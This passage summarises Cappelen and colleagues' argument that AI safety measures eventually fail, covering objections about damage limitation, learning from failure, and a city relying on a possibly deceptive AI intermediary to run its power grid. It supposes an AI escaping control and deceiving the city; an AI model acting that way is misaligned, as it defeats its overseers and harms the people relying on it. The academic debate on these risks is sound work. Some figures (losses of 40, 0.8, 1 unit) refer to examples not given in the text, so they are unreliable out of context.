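Critics of the argument can deny that failure is certain, because if safety improves faster than the danger grows, the total chance of failure may stay small forever. This could happen if, for example, the chance of an AI escaping halved every year. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving this fast. Every safeguard depends on what they call bottlenecks, such as fallible programmers and regulators, which limit how reliable it can become. They also think harm is easier to cause than to prevent, because protection has to be nearly perfect and damage doesn't need to be precise. Even if safety and danger are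 evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the more damage it does. These are reasons for pessimism about very powerful AI, but they don't show that failure is certain within any period people care about.

Another reply is to limit the damage. A net below the climber makes a high fall less harmful, and handles fixed to the rock can both prevent a fall and slow one. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles might be a good idea even though they help her climb higher. But they worry that such measures face the same human bottlenecks, and that some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone.

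A critic could also object that the first failure isn't the only thing that matters, since people might learn from it or the benefits of AI might outweigh it. Cappelen and colleagues give an example that supports this objection, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and somebody can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but is obviously still right. They reply that the example assumes the later attacks will happen whatever anyone does, whereas safety measures may change when an AI disaster happens. For the city with the power grid, the benefits of relying on the source outweigh the increase in expected loss if they are worth more than 1 unit.

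For intermediaries, the premise most open to challenge is that failure gets worse as the safeguard succeeds. The climber falls harder the higher she goes, but a city can use a better intermediary without having more to lose if it fails. If the city keeps its engineers and a way to run the grid by hand, so that a deception causes a loss of at most 40, the same intermediary brings the expected loss down to 0.8. The city could also cut off the source for one day each month and see what stops working. It would have to keep paying engineers who seem to have nothing to do, and the longer the intermediary works without an obvious failure, the harder it will be to persuade voters that they are worth the money.
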